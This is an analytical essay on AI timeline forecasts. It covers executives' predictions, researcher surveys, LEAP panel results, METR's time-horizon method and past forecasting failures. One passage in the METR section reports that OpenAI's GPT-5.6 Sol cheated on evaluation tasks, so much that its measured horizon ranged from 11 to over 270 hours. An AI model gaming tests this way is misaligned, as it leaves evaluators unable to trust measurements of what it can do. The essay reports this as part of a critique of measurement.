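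To find signs that would appear before July 2027, Greenblatt compressed the sequence of events in AI 2027 to about 60% of its length, so that it ended with powerful AI in March 2027. On that schedule, AI makes a company's research engineers 1.8 times as productive by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and 5 times by September, and it automates their work entirely by December. Greenblatt himself expected them to be about 1.75 times as productive at the end of 2026. His main reason was METR's time-horizon trend, which then pointed to AI completing 16-hour tasks with about a 50% success rate by the end of the year, far short of automating all engineering.

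Progress in 2026 seems to have been faster than Greenblatt expected. Kokotajlo's August estimate of a 2x coding speed-up was above what Greenblatt had expected for December. The 4x that Anthropic's staff reported would put Anthropic between the June and September milestones on the schedule he thought unlikely. Staff may well overestimate how much their tools help them. Even if they don't, Greenblatt had said in advance that a 3x speed-up in June, along with AI that usually finished multi-week tasks, would raise his estimate only from 6% to about 15%.

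Amodei's stated timeline has moved later by most of a year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), published in June, he wrote that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws (the tendency of AI to improve predictably with more computing power) "continue for only a year or two longer". That gives a window from about mid-2027 to mid-2028, which starts roughly when Greenblatt's test ends. He does not describe the change as a delay there. Greenblatt had wanted Anthropic to revise its prediction during 2026 if it was going wrong, and had worried that the company would not admit the error.

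By autumn, Anthropic was raising money from the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported in October that AI did not yet have the capacity for recursive self-improvement, a capacity close to the first item on Greenblatt's list. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic nevertheless makes that capacity the core of its business plan in the filing, and claims that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. After the shares began trading, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* suggested that talk of AGI "may be premature".

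If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, the prediction might still have missed only narrowly. Greenblatt places powerful AI about halfway between a Superhuman AI Researcher and AI that can do any remote job. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed down.

### "90 percent of the code"

Amodei made another prediction in March 2025, and its deadline has passed. He said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and added that by the following March AI "may" be producing "essentially all" of it. Programmers, he said, would still decide what a program should do and how to design it. Greenblatt collected this statement and Amodei's later defences of it in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*.

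The deadline fell between June and September 2025. Amodei had not specified whose code he meant or what counted as code. A count might include only merged code, which engineers have added to a shared codebase, or it might also include every script that someone runs once and throws away.

In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, a range that meets his prediction of 90% only at the top. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Several articles reported only the first answer. Greenblatt blamed Amodei for this more than the journalists, because Amodei never clearly corrected the record.

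Greenblatt's check drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't verify it. He concluded that Claude wrote about 50% of merged code across the company and about 90% on a minority of teams. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than 50% if it included all code that was at all useful, such as one-off scripts.

The claimed share of code written by AI rose over the following months. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote that Claude had produced all of his code for over two months and "pretty much 100%" of the company's. A spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70–90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Anthropic later said that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

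AI wrote a much smaller share of code elsewhere. Nolan reports that in April 2025 Microsoft put its share at about 30%, and that Salesforce gave a similar number. A January 2026 study in *Science* found that AI had written about 29% of Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a smaller share in other countries.

| Reading of "the code" | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
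| All code everywhere | About 30% at Microsoft in April 2025; about 29% of US Python functions in the *Science* study | Wrong by a wide margin |
| Anthropic's merged code | About 50% in October 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Wrong at the deadline, much closer a year after the prediction |
| Some Anthropic teams' code | About 90% on a minority of teams in October 2025 | Roughly right, possibly a little late |
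| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Probably closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Possibly right, but hard to measure |

Amodei was talking about programming in general and did not mention Anthropic, so most listeners would have taken his prediction to cover code across the industry. Greenblatt charitably applied it only to Anthropic, and it still failed. Even fourteen months after the prediction, the company's published figure of "over 80%" did not establish that AI was writing 90% of its code. The prediction comes closest to being correct if it refers only to some teams, but Amodei introduced that reading only after the deadline.

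The failed prediction counts against Amodei, but only moderately. Greenblatt took "three to six months" to imply a median of about four and a half months and a probability of about 65% by six months, which leaves a 35% chance of a miss. He estimated that he would have gained "a little over 1 bit" on Amodei, meaning that he would have considered a miss slightly more than twice as likely as Amodei did, or about 75% likely.

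Amodei said only that AI "may" be writing "essentially all" code by March 2026, so the second half of his prediction can't be scored. At Davos in January 2026 he made a larger claim, reported by Nolan, that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineers' work from start to finish. That puts the deadline between July 2026 and January 2027, and checking the prediction will require deciding what counts as "most" of an engineer's work.

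### Why lines of code do not measure productivity

In autumn 2025, when Claude probably wrote most of Anthropic's committed code, the company's employees said it sped them up by only 20–40%. Greenblatt guessed that even if Claude wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

Part of the reason is that engineers do much besides write code. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and 60% on design, review and meetings. If AI does 90% of the coding instantly, the same work takes 60% + 4% = 64% as long, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. In practice the engineer also has to instruct the AI and check its output, so the gain is smaller.

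AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. An engineer might still write 1,000 lines a week by hand and have Claude add 9,000 lines of charts and convenience tools. AI would then be writing 90% of the code, but the engineer would be doing the same work at the same pace, with some minor extras. Greenblatt's rules for judging the prediction would count all 10,000 lines, provided they were the sort of thing employees might have written.

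A reader of his post objected that good companies hold engineers responsible for the quality of the code they merge. The reader argued that if AI wrote 90% of merged code and productivity less than doubled, quality must have fallen a long way. But the extra 9,000 lines could be flawless and still be worth little. The objection would hold if AI replaced hand-written lines one for one and engineers did nothing but write code.

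Amodei complained that people thought his prediction had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. He was right that this was a poor test, but the same reasoning makes the prediction less useful as an early sign of powerful AI. Even if Claude had written 90% of the code on time, outsiders would have known little about how close it was to doing AI research on its own.

### Hassabis's shrinking estimate

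Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, used to give later dates than his competitors. In 2025, he predicted that AGI would arrive in five to ten years, which Time called "rather pessimistic" by industry standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted AGI within Donald Trump's second term, and Amodei had said it could come as early as 2026. By October 2026, Hassabis was saying two to three years. An estimate in "years from now" implies a later date each time it is repeated, so the table also gives calendar dates.

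| When he spoke | Estimate | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | five to ten years | end of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | early 2031 to early 2036 |
| April 2026 | "very good chance" within five years | by spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

Between December and October, the early end of Hassabis's range moved by about two years and the late end by about six. The revision mostly removed the later dates. He gave no probability for either range, so it is unclear whether he now thinks a date in the 2030s is unlikely or just didn't mention it. Accounts of his earlier 2026 estimate also differ. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* notes that the Wall Street Journal's profile gave it as three to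 five years, while other outlets cite longer estimates.

Hassabis's definition of AGI may have changed too. At Davos in January, he said AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including those needed to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He also included physical skills such as those of athletes, and said nobody should turn AGI into "a marketing term". In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared these remarks with a Stanford talk a few months later, in which Hassabis predicted AGI in "2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus agrees with the January remarks and expects no AGI this decade.

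Reports of the October profile again describe AGI as human-level cognition, without mentioning bodies. If Hassabis has dropped the physical requirement, some of the shift comes from predicting an easier event. He proposes testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports a version that uses knowledge up to 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Either test would be much easier to judge than "human-level", although an AI that passed might still lack many other human abilities.

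Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI changed more than his list of what is still missing. In January he said in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. His list in April was nearly the same, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He also said that his view had not changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted AGI in 20 years. That would mean 2030, the start of the range Hassabis had given in December. In May he attributed his growing confidence to the progress of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Tom's Guide still presented continual learning and memory as unsolved when it reported the October estimate. Assessing the revision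 would require knowing which of these problems he now thinks is close to a solution.

### Does provocative language discredit the date?

Hassabis chose some of his words to create urgency. In May 2026 he told an audience that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which technological progress runs away from human control. When Axios asked him about the phrase, he said he had used terms that were "a little bit provocative" partly because he wanted to make people prepare (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

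He was talking about his language in May. Tom's Guide repeated the admission in its article on the October estimate, where readers could easily think it applied to the new number. In the May interview he also said he broadly expected AGI around 2030, but he did not say he had shaded that date. The newsletter version, Axios (2026), called it his "central estimate".

The admission is a good reason to ignore the metaphor and a weaker reason to discount the date, since someone who wants governments to hurry might say "two to three years" even if he didn't quite believe it. But Hassabis kept to five to ten years while his rivals were giving much earlier dates, and in April he called AI "a bit overhyped" for the coming year. He would have had little reason to do either if he cared only about creating urgency. His October estimate is probably a fairly honest report of what he thinks, though he may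 be wrong.

### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI has also set a target date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, announced it in autumn 2025. He described it as one of OpenAI's "internal goals" and said "we absolutely may be quite wrong" about the dates. Greenblatt found it unclear how much confidence OpenAI was expressing, or to what extent the date was a prediction.

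If OpenAI missed its target date, that would show that its plan had slipped, but it would be weak evidence of how well OpenAI forecasts, since its leaders may privately expect a later date. Anthropic can't defend its own date this way, because it wrote that it expected powerful AI to emerge by then.

A claim of success would also need checking, because OpenAI would be judging its own system. Greenblatt's first criterion for powerful AI is a stricter test than a company announcement. To meet it, AI must be able to advance AI research without human help at least about as fast as human researchers would.

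### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

Predictions by company leaders deserve some extra weight because leaders see unreleased systems, internal test results and plans for the next training run. Amodei's prediction about code shows how much this can matter. He was wrong about the deadline and the rest of the industry, but he saw early where his own company was heading. In spring 2025 AI wrote about 30% of Microsoft's code, and an outsider looking at that figure would have had little reason to expect Anthropic's share to pass 80% the following year.

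The same leaders have a lot at stake. CBS News reported that Anthropic was expected to be worth over $1 trillion at its flotation, and investors who think powerful AI is decades away would presumably pay less. Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist in August 2026 and still runs the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May. Predicting a near date can also help companies recruit staff who want to be there when powerful AI arrives. Both men also want to influence policy. Anthropic included its predicted date in advice to the White House, and Amodei's June essay argues that powerful AI is near and that legislators are therefore moving too slowly. Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

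These interests do not all favour early dates. Alarming predictions may lead to regulation and put off customers. Anthropic's share filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks", but Zvi thought it played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Share filings routinely list many risks, so a long list is weak evidence of what the executives believe.

Insiders also disagree with one another. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic other than Amodei and Clark whose timelines were as short as the company's official timeline, though he thought many employees had timelines only somewhat longer. In 2025 the heads of three leading AI companies all had access to unreleased systems but gave dates ranging from 2026 to 2035, so even forecasts made with inside information evidently depend heavily on judgement. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to found a company to build it,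 so an executive can be sincere and still come from an unusually optimistic group.

Insiders should have the greatest advantage on facts about the present, and less of one on events several years away. Even for claims about the present, reliability depends on where the claim is made. Greenblatt says he believes specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new models, because the company has more safeguards against falsehoods there. He puts little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, especially those that make AI progress look faster or his past predictions look better. Greenblatt would like company leaders to predict what their systems will do in the next 3–12 months, with clear criteria for success. He worries that criticism like his will discourage them from making any specific predictions, so he has promised to praise those who do.

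## Surveys, forecasting panels and capability charts

Instead of an executive's predicted date, people can cite a survey of thousands of researchers, a panel of forecasters, or a graph of measured progress. These sources reduce the influence of any one speaker's bias, but someone still has to word the questions, combine the answers and choose the test tasks, and those choices can move a date by decades.

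### One question in two wordings

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. AI Impacts asked one random group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It asked another group when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which it calls "full automation of labor". It told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

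An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. A consistent forecaster would therefore put full automation no later than HLMI, but the researchers put it 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but at least one of the dates must be a poor guide to what researchers believe about human-level AI. The gap was also over 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

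Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, though they mention some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which makes the 2047 date a conditional forecast. The other group first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date. An experiment that swapped the preamble and the warm-up questions between the groups would be needed to find out how much each matters.

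A smaller wording effect appears throughout the survey. Half the participants gave the number of years until they would put the chance of an event at 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For HLMI, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the same effect in the raw answers, where the median answer to "how long until a 50% chance?" was 20 years, but the median probability for 20 years was only 30%. The published date of 2047 combines answers from both formats.

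### From thousands of answers to one year

AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each participant's three answers, then takes the mean of the participants' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

The mean and the median can differ a lot when opinion is lopsided. If three researchers give probabilities of 2%, 5% and 80% for some year, the mean is 29% and the median is 5%. Adamczewski used medians and pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, which gave a 50% date of 2073. He has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, so 2073 isn't a correction of 2047, but the gap shows how much the date depends on choices that aren't visible in the headline.

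The researchers also disagree widely with each other. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. He recommends giving two years, each with a probability, instead of one year, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. This is harder to quote than "2047", but it shows that the range is wide.

Grace and colleagues gave both dates in their summary, but Adamczewski found evidence that other people report the HLMI date far more often. AI Impacts once led with it too. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) announced "37 years until a 50% chance of HLMI", though she added that this "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the gap between the two dates but wrongly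 describes HLMI as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This much lower bar makes the gap look less puzzling than it is.

### A survey that was 21 months old on publication

AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026. Participants had answered in December 2024, according to the Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

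| Answers given | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An author who wants an early date can cite 2042, and one who wants a late date can cite 2098 from the same survey.

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled. If these staff expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the survey's dates are somewhat later than those the whole field would give.

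The delay probably matters more. The participants answered before METR published its first time-horizon paper in March 2025 and AI 2027 came out that April. "Researchers expect HLMI by 2042" therefore describes opinion at the end of 2024. Subtracting a couple of years doesn't bring it up to date, because the HLMI date moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds and by five in the next 14 months. Press coverage can also hide the delay. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* presented the October 2023 answers as new when a journal published them two years later.

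The 2026 review also mentions a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The last two HLMI dates, 24 and 18 years away, fit this pattern. But the 2016 date was 45 years away, and the predicted year has since moved 19 years earlier, so these researchers have not simply kept pushing the date back.

An easier definition produces much earlier forecasts. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five, so 66% thought it already existed or would within five years. The sample was small and the survey was nearly two years more recent than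 AI Impacts' latest, so the definition may explain only part of the difference.

### What "AGI by 2050" means

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains that LEAP favours testable questions, such as when self-driving cars will make 20% of American ride-hailing trips, over vague claims about AGI. The Economist article where he learned of the panel remarked that some of the grandest claims about AI "may be made with at least one eye on marketing".

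The panel's medians leave out considerable uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that variation in the experts' forecasts came about equally from disagreement between experts and from each expert's own uncertainty. They also found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence.

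In spring 2026 the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all.

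The median expert gave the event an 80% probability and, if it does occur, a median year of 2050. A heading in the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up shortens this to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", although the text underneath gives the condition. Multiplying the 50% chance implied by a median year by 80% gives the experts' overall view as roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

| By | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
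|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

"Experts expect AGI in 2050" therefore overstates the result, since on these figures experts think AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2050 or never. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if the conditional probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

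These products are only approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Consider three invented panellists:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 10% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' overall probabilities is 10%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact answer when the panellists rank in the same order on both questions. Panellists who are more confident that AGI will come probably also tend to expect it sooner, so 40% is likely a decent estimate for LEAP. The institute could check this by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

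The LEAP date is also oddly late compared with AI Impacts'. LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050, even assuming it comes this century, while AI Impacts' participants put HLMI at 2042. LEAP's AGI has to beat better-than-average professionals, but in most other ways it is an easier target than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and can cost more than a human. LEAP's date may be later partly because its panel includes economists and policy researchers, and because it requires a product on the market and a majority vote.

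### The dispute over "a 23% chance"

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description, at that point, as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

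Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and titotal, who had earlier criticised the AI 2027 timeline model in detail, wrote a full analysis of the error. For example, one expert might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that every panellist votes "rapid", and a 77% chance that none do. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to vote "rapid" by mistake. Both might answer 23%, although the second thinks there is no chance of rapid progress.

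One LEAP report author, speaking in a personal capacity, defended the question on the grounds that asking people to predict a later judgement by the panel lets the institute reward accuracy where no objective answer exists, and that researchers had used the method before. The author initially argued that the answers could still be presented as probabilities if the institute added the words "best matching". The institute then went further and reworded both the report and the post, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The change seems right, because nobody can tell from the answers whether the old figure was close to the experts' real average probability, though it may have been if they expected near-unanimous votes.

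The critics also thought the "slow" scenario was too fast to be the slowest option. It included household robots that can make coffee and AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The LEAP author replied that panellists who expected something slower could still choose it as the closest match, and that some people had instead complained that it had already happened. The 2026 AGI question avoids the problem with vote shares because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

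### How METR builds its graph

METR's time-horizon graph looks more objective than a survey because it plots the performance of AI systems that already exist. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. METR assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a couple of seconds and the longest about eight hours.
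2. It paid skilled people to do them, with bonuses for speed or success. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times.
3. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times.
4. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% and plots this "50% time horizon" against the model's release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.

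In the original paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

The curve in step 4 has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts H at 16 hours or more. The model's 80% horizon is 3 hours and 6 minutes. Someone who asks for 80% reliability instead of 50% thus gets a figure at least five times shorter.

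METR also notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. With H at 16 hours, the two published horizons imply a β of about 0.84, and the same curve reaches 98% at tasks of just under ten minutes. The same model could therefore be described by either "16 hours" or "ten minutes", depending on the required success rate, though this is only a rough illustration because it extends the curve well beyond what METR reports.

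### What readers wrongly infer from it

The horizon is expressed as the time a person would need for a task, and a model that succeeds usually finishes much faster. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* introduces the metric as a measure of "how long AI can work autonomously" and compares five hours to a workday. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) correctly says that the horizon does not measure continuous runtime.

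The horizon doesn't cover every kind of job either. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The human times come from people with little background in the project, such as new hires or freelancers, so an employee who knows the code could often do a "two-hour" task much faster.

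A company also cannot simply give a model every task below its horizon. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explains that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation. Even if a model needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, published by the research group Epoch AI when the best 50% horizons were about an hour, made a related argument. It concluded that nobody should be surprised if AI had not yet automated many real tasks far shorter than that.

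A timeline claim based on the graph needs at least two more premises, that the trend will continue and that some task length amounts to AGI. Scott Alexander relies on both in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where he uses the graph as part of his case for a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He also lists reasons the trend might break, and expects a separate delay before AI does those jobs. LEAP's experts seem to reject at least one of the premises, since their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours is 2030, two decades before their median date for AGI.

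Capability measurements are becoming unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different results depending on how it scored the tasks on which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
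| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval in the middle row extends beyond five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that adds thousands of pounds when someone puts on boots.

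### Naam's case against the extrapolations

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam based his case against such charts on data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had published how often AI succeeded at its staff's research tasks of different lengths, and Google DeepMind had released a similar chart. By Naam's reading, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google DeepMind and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

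Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's real-work figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score for AI models. In METR's sample, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with about five extra ECI points. The ECI-based estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real-work figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. Naam says the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

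He doesn't accuse METR or the forecasters of bad faith. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messy work people do in practice. He credits METR with understanding this and working on better tests. He also notes that AI 2027 had warned of a possible gap between benchmark times and real ones.

Part of the gap comes from METR's choice of human baseline. Naam reports an estimate that experts can be up to ten times as fast as METR's low-context workers. If OpenAI and Google measure task length by their own experts' time, that could shrink the unexplained gap to a factor of three or four. Naam is right that some gap remains, but a fixed factor matters less than it sounds when growth is exponential. At one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap is about 20 months of progress, and a threefold or fourfold gap is six to eight months.

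Naam's more serious point is that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, no fixed correction will make the extrapolated dates accurate. But four months at one company is a short record, and OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give to AI. If they hand over harder work as they come to trust it, the success rate on tasks of a given length could stay flat while the AI improves. They might also avoid tasks they expect it to fail, which would make the AI look better than it is.

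Other company data suggest faster progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used to run AI for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. The OpenAI figure is compatible with Naam's view, as staff could be giving AI many more short tasks. The Mythos Preview figure is harder to reconcile with it, though choosing well between research options is a different skill from completing a long project.

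Anthropic's task data might help settle the question, but the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam says that when METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence and judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the company's recent acceleration, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling parts.

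## How past and recent forecasts have scored

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and others often respond to a new date by saying that the old ones were all wrong. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the predictions of people who fear AI have been "nearly without exception, wrong". Whether today's predictions should also be dismissed depends on why the old ones failed.

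### The argument from past failure

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every past prediction that human-level AI would arrive by some date has failed.
2. Today's predictions share whatever made the earlier ones fail.
3. So today's predictions will probably fail as well.

If human-level AI does not exist yet, the first premise could hardly be false. Until something arrives, every expired prediction of its arrival has failed, whether the arrival is one year away or a hundred. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a 1957 talk in which Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. From 1967 onwards, a sceptic could have pointed out that this prediction had failed, even in 1996, the year before the computer Deep Blue beat the champion.

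The record shows that confident experts can be decades too early, which is a good reason to distrust a date that rests only on an expert's confidence. But without its second premise, the argument doesn't apply to the dates people give now.

### What Simon and Minsky predicted

Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Most lists date it to 1965 and Muehlhauser to 1960, so the deadline was 1985 or 1980, and the prediction failed either way. But in the same passage Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some less routine problems and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. That may be too generous, since "any work" is a very broad claim about ability, though Simon was not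 predicting that everyone would be out of work by the 1980s.

The most famous prediction attributed to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, may not be his. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article, Darrach (1970) quoted him as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot the article describes, said that Darrach reported seeing it do things that nobody had shown him. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". All this makes the article a poor source for Minsky's views, though it doesn't prove that he was misquoted.

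Minsky himself wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is about 30 years, his forecast had failed by 1997. I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote about machines designing better machines, was also wrong, but he stated his uncertainty more explicitly. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. By 1970 he was predicting an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

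Famous quotations also exaggerate how optimistic the field was. In 1972, researchers surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Only 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, while 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. The largest group's forecast has not been proved wrong, but it is rarely quoted today.

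### Do new predictions resemble the failed ones?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) provides the best-known evidence for the second premise. Armstrong and Sotala took 95 timeline predictions from a database going back to 1950, and Armstrong reduced each to a single date. For example, he used the midpoint of a range, and if someone had predicted only superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted.

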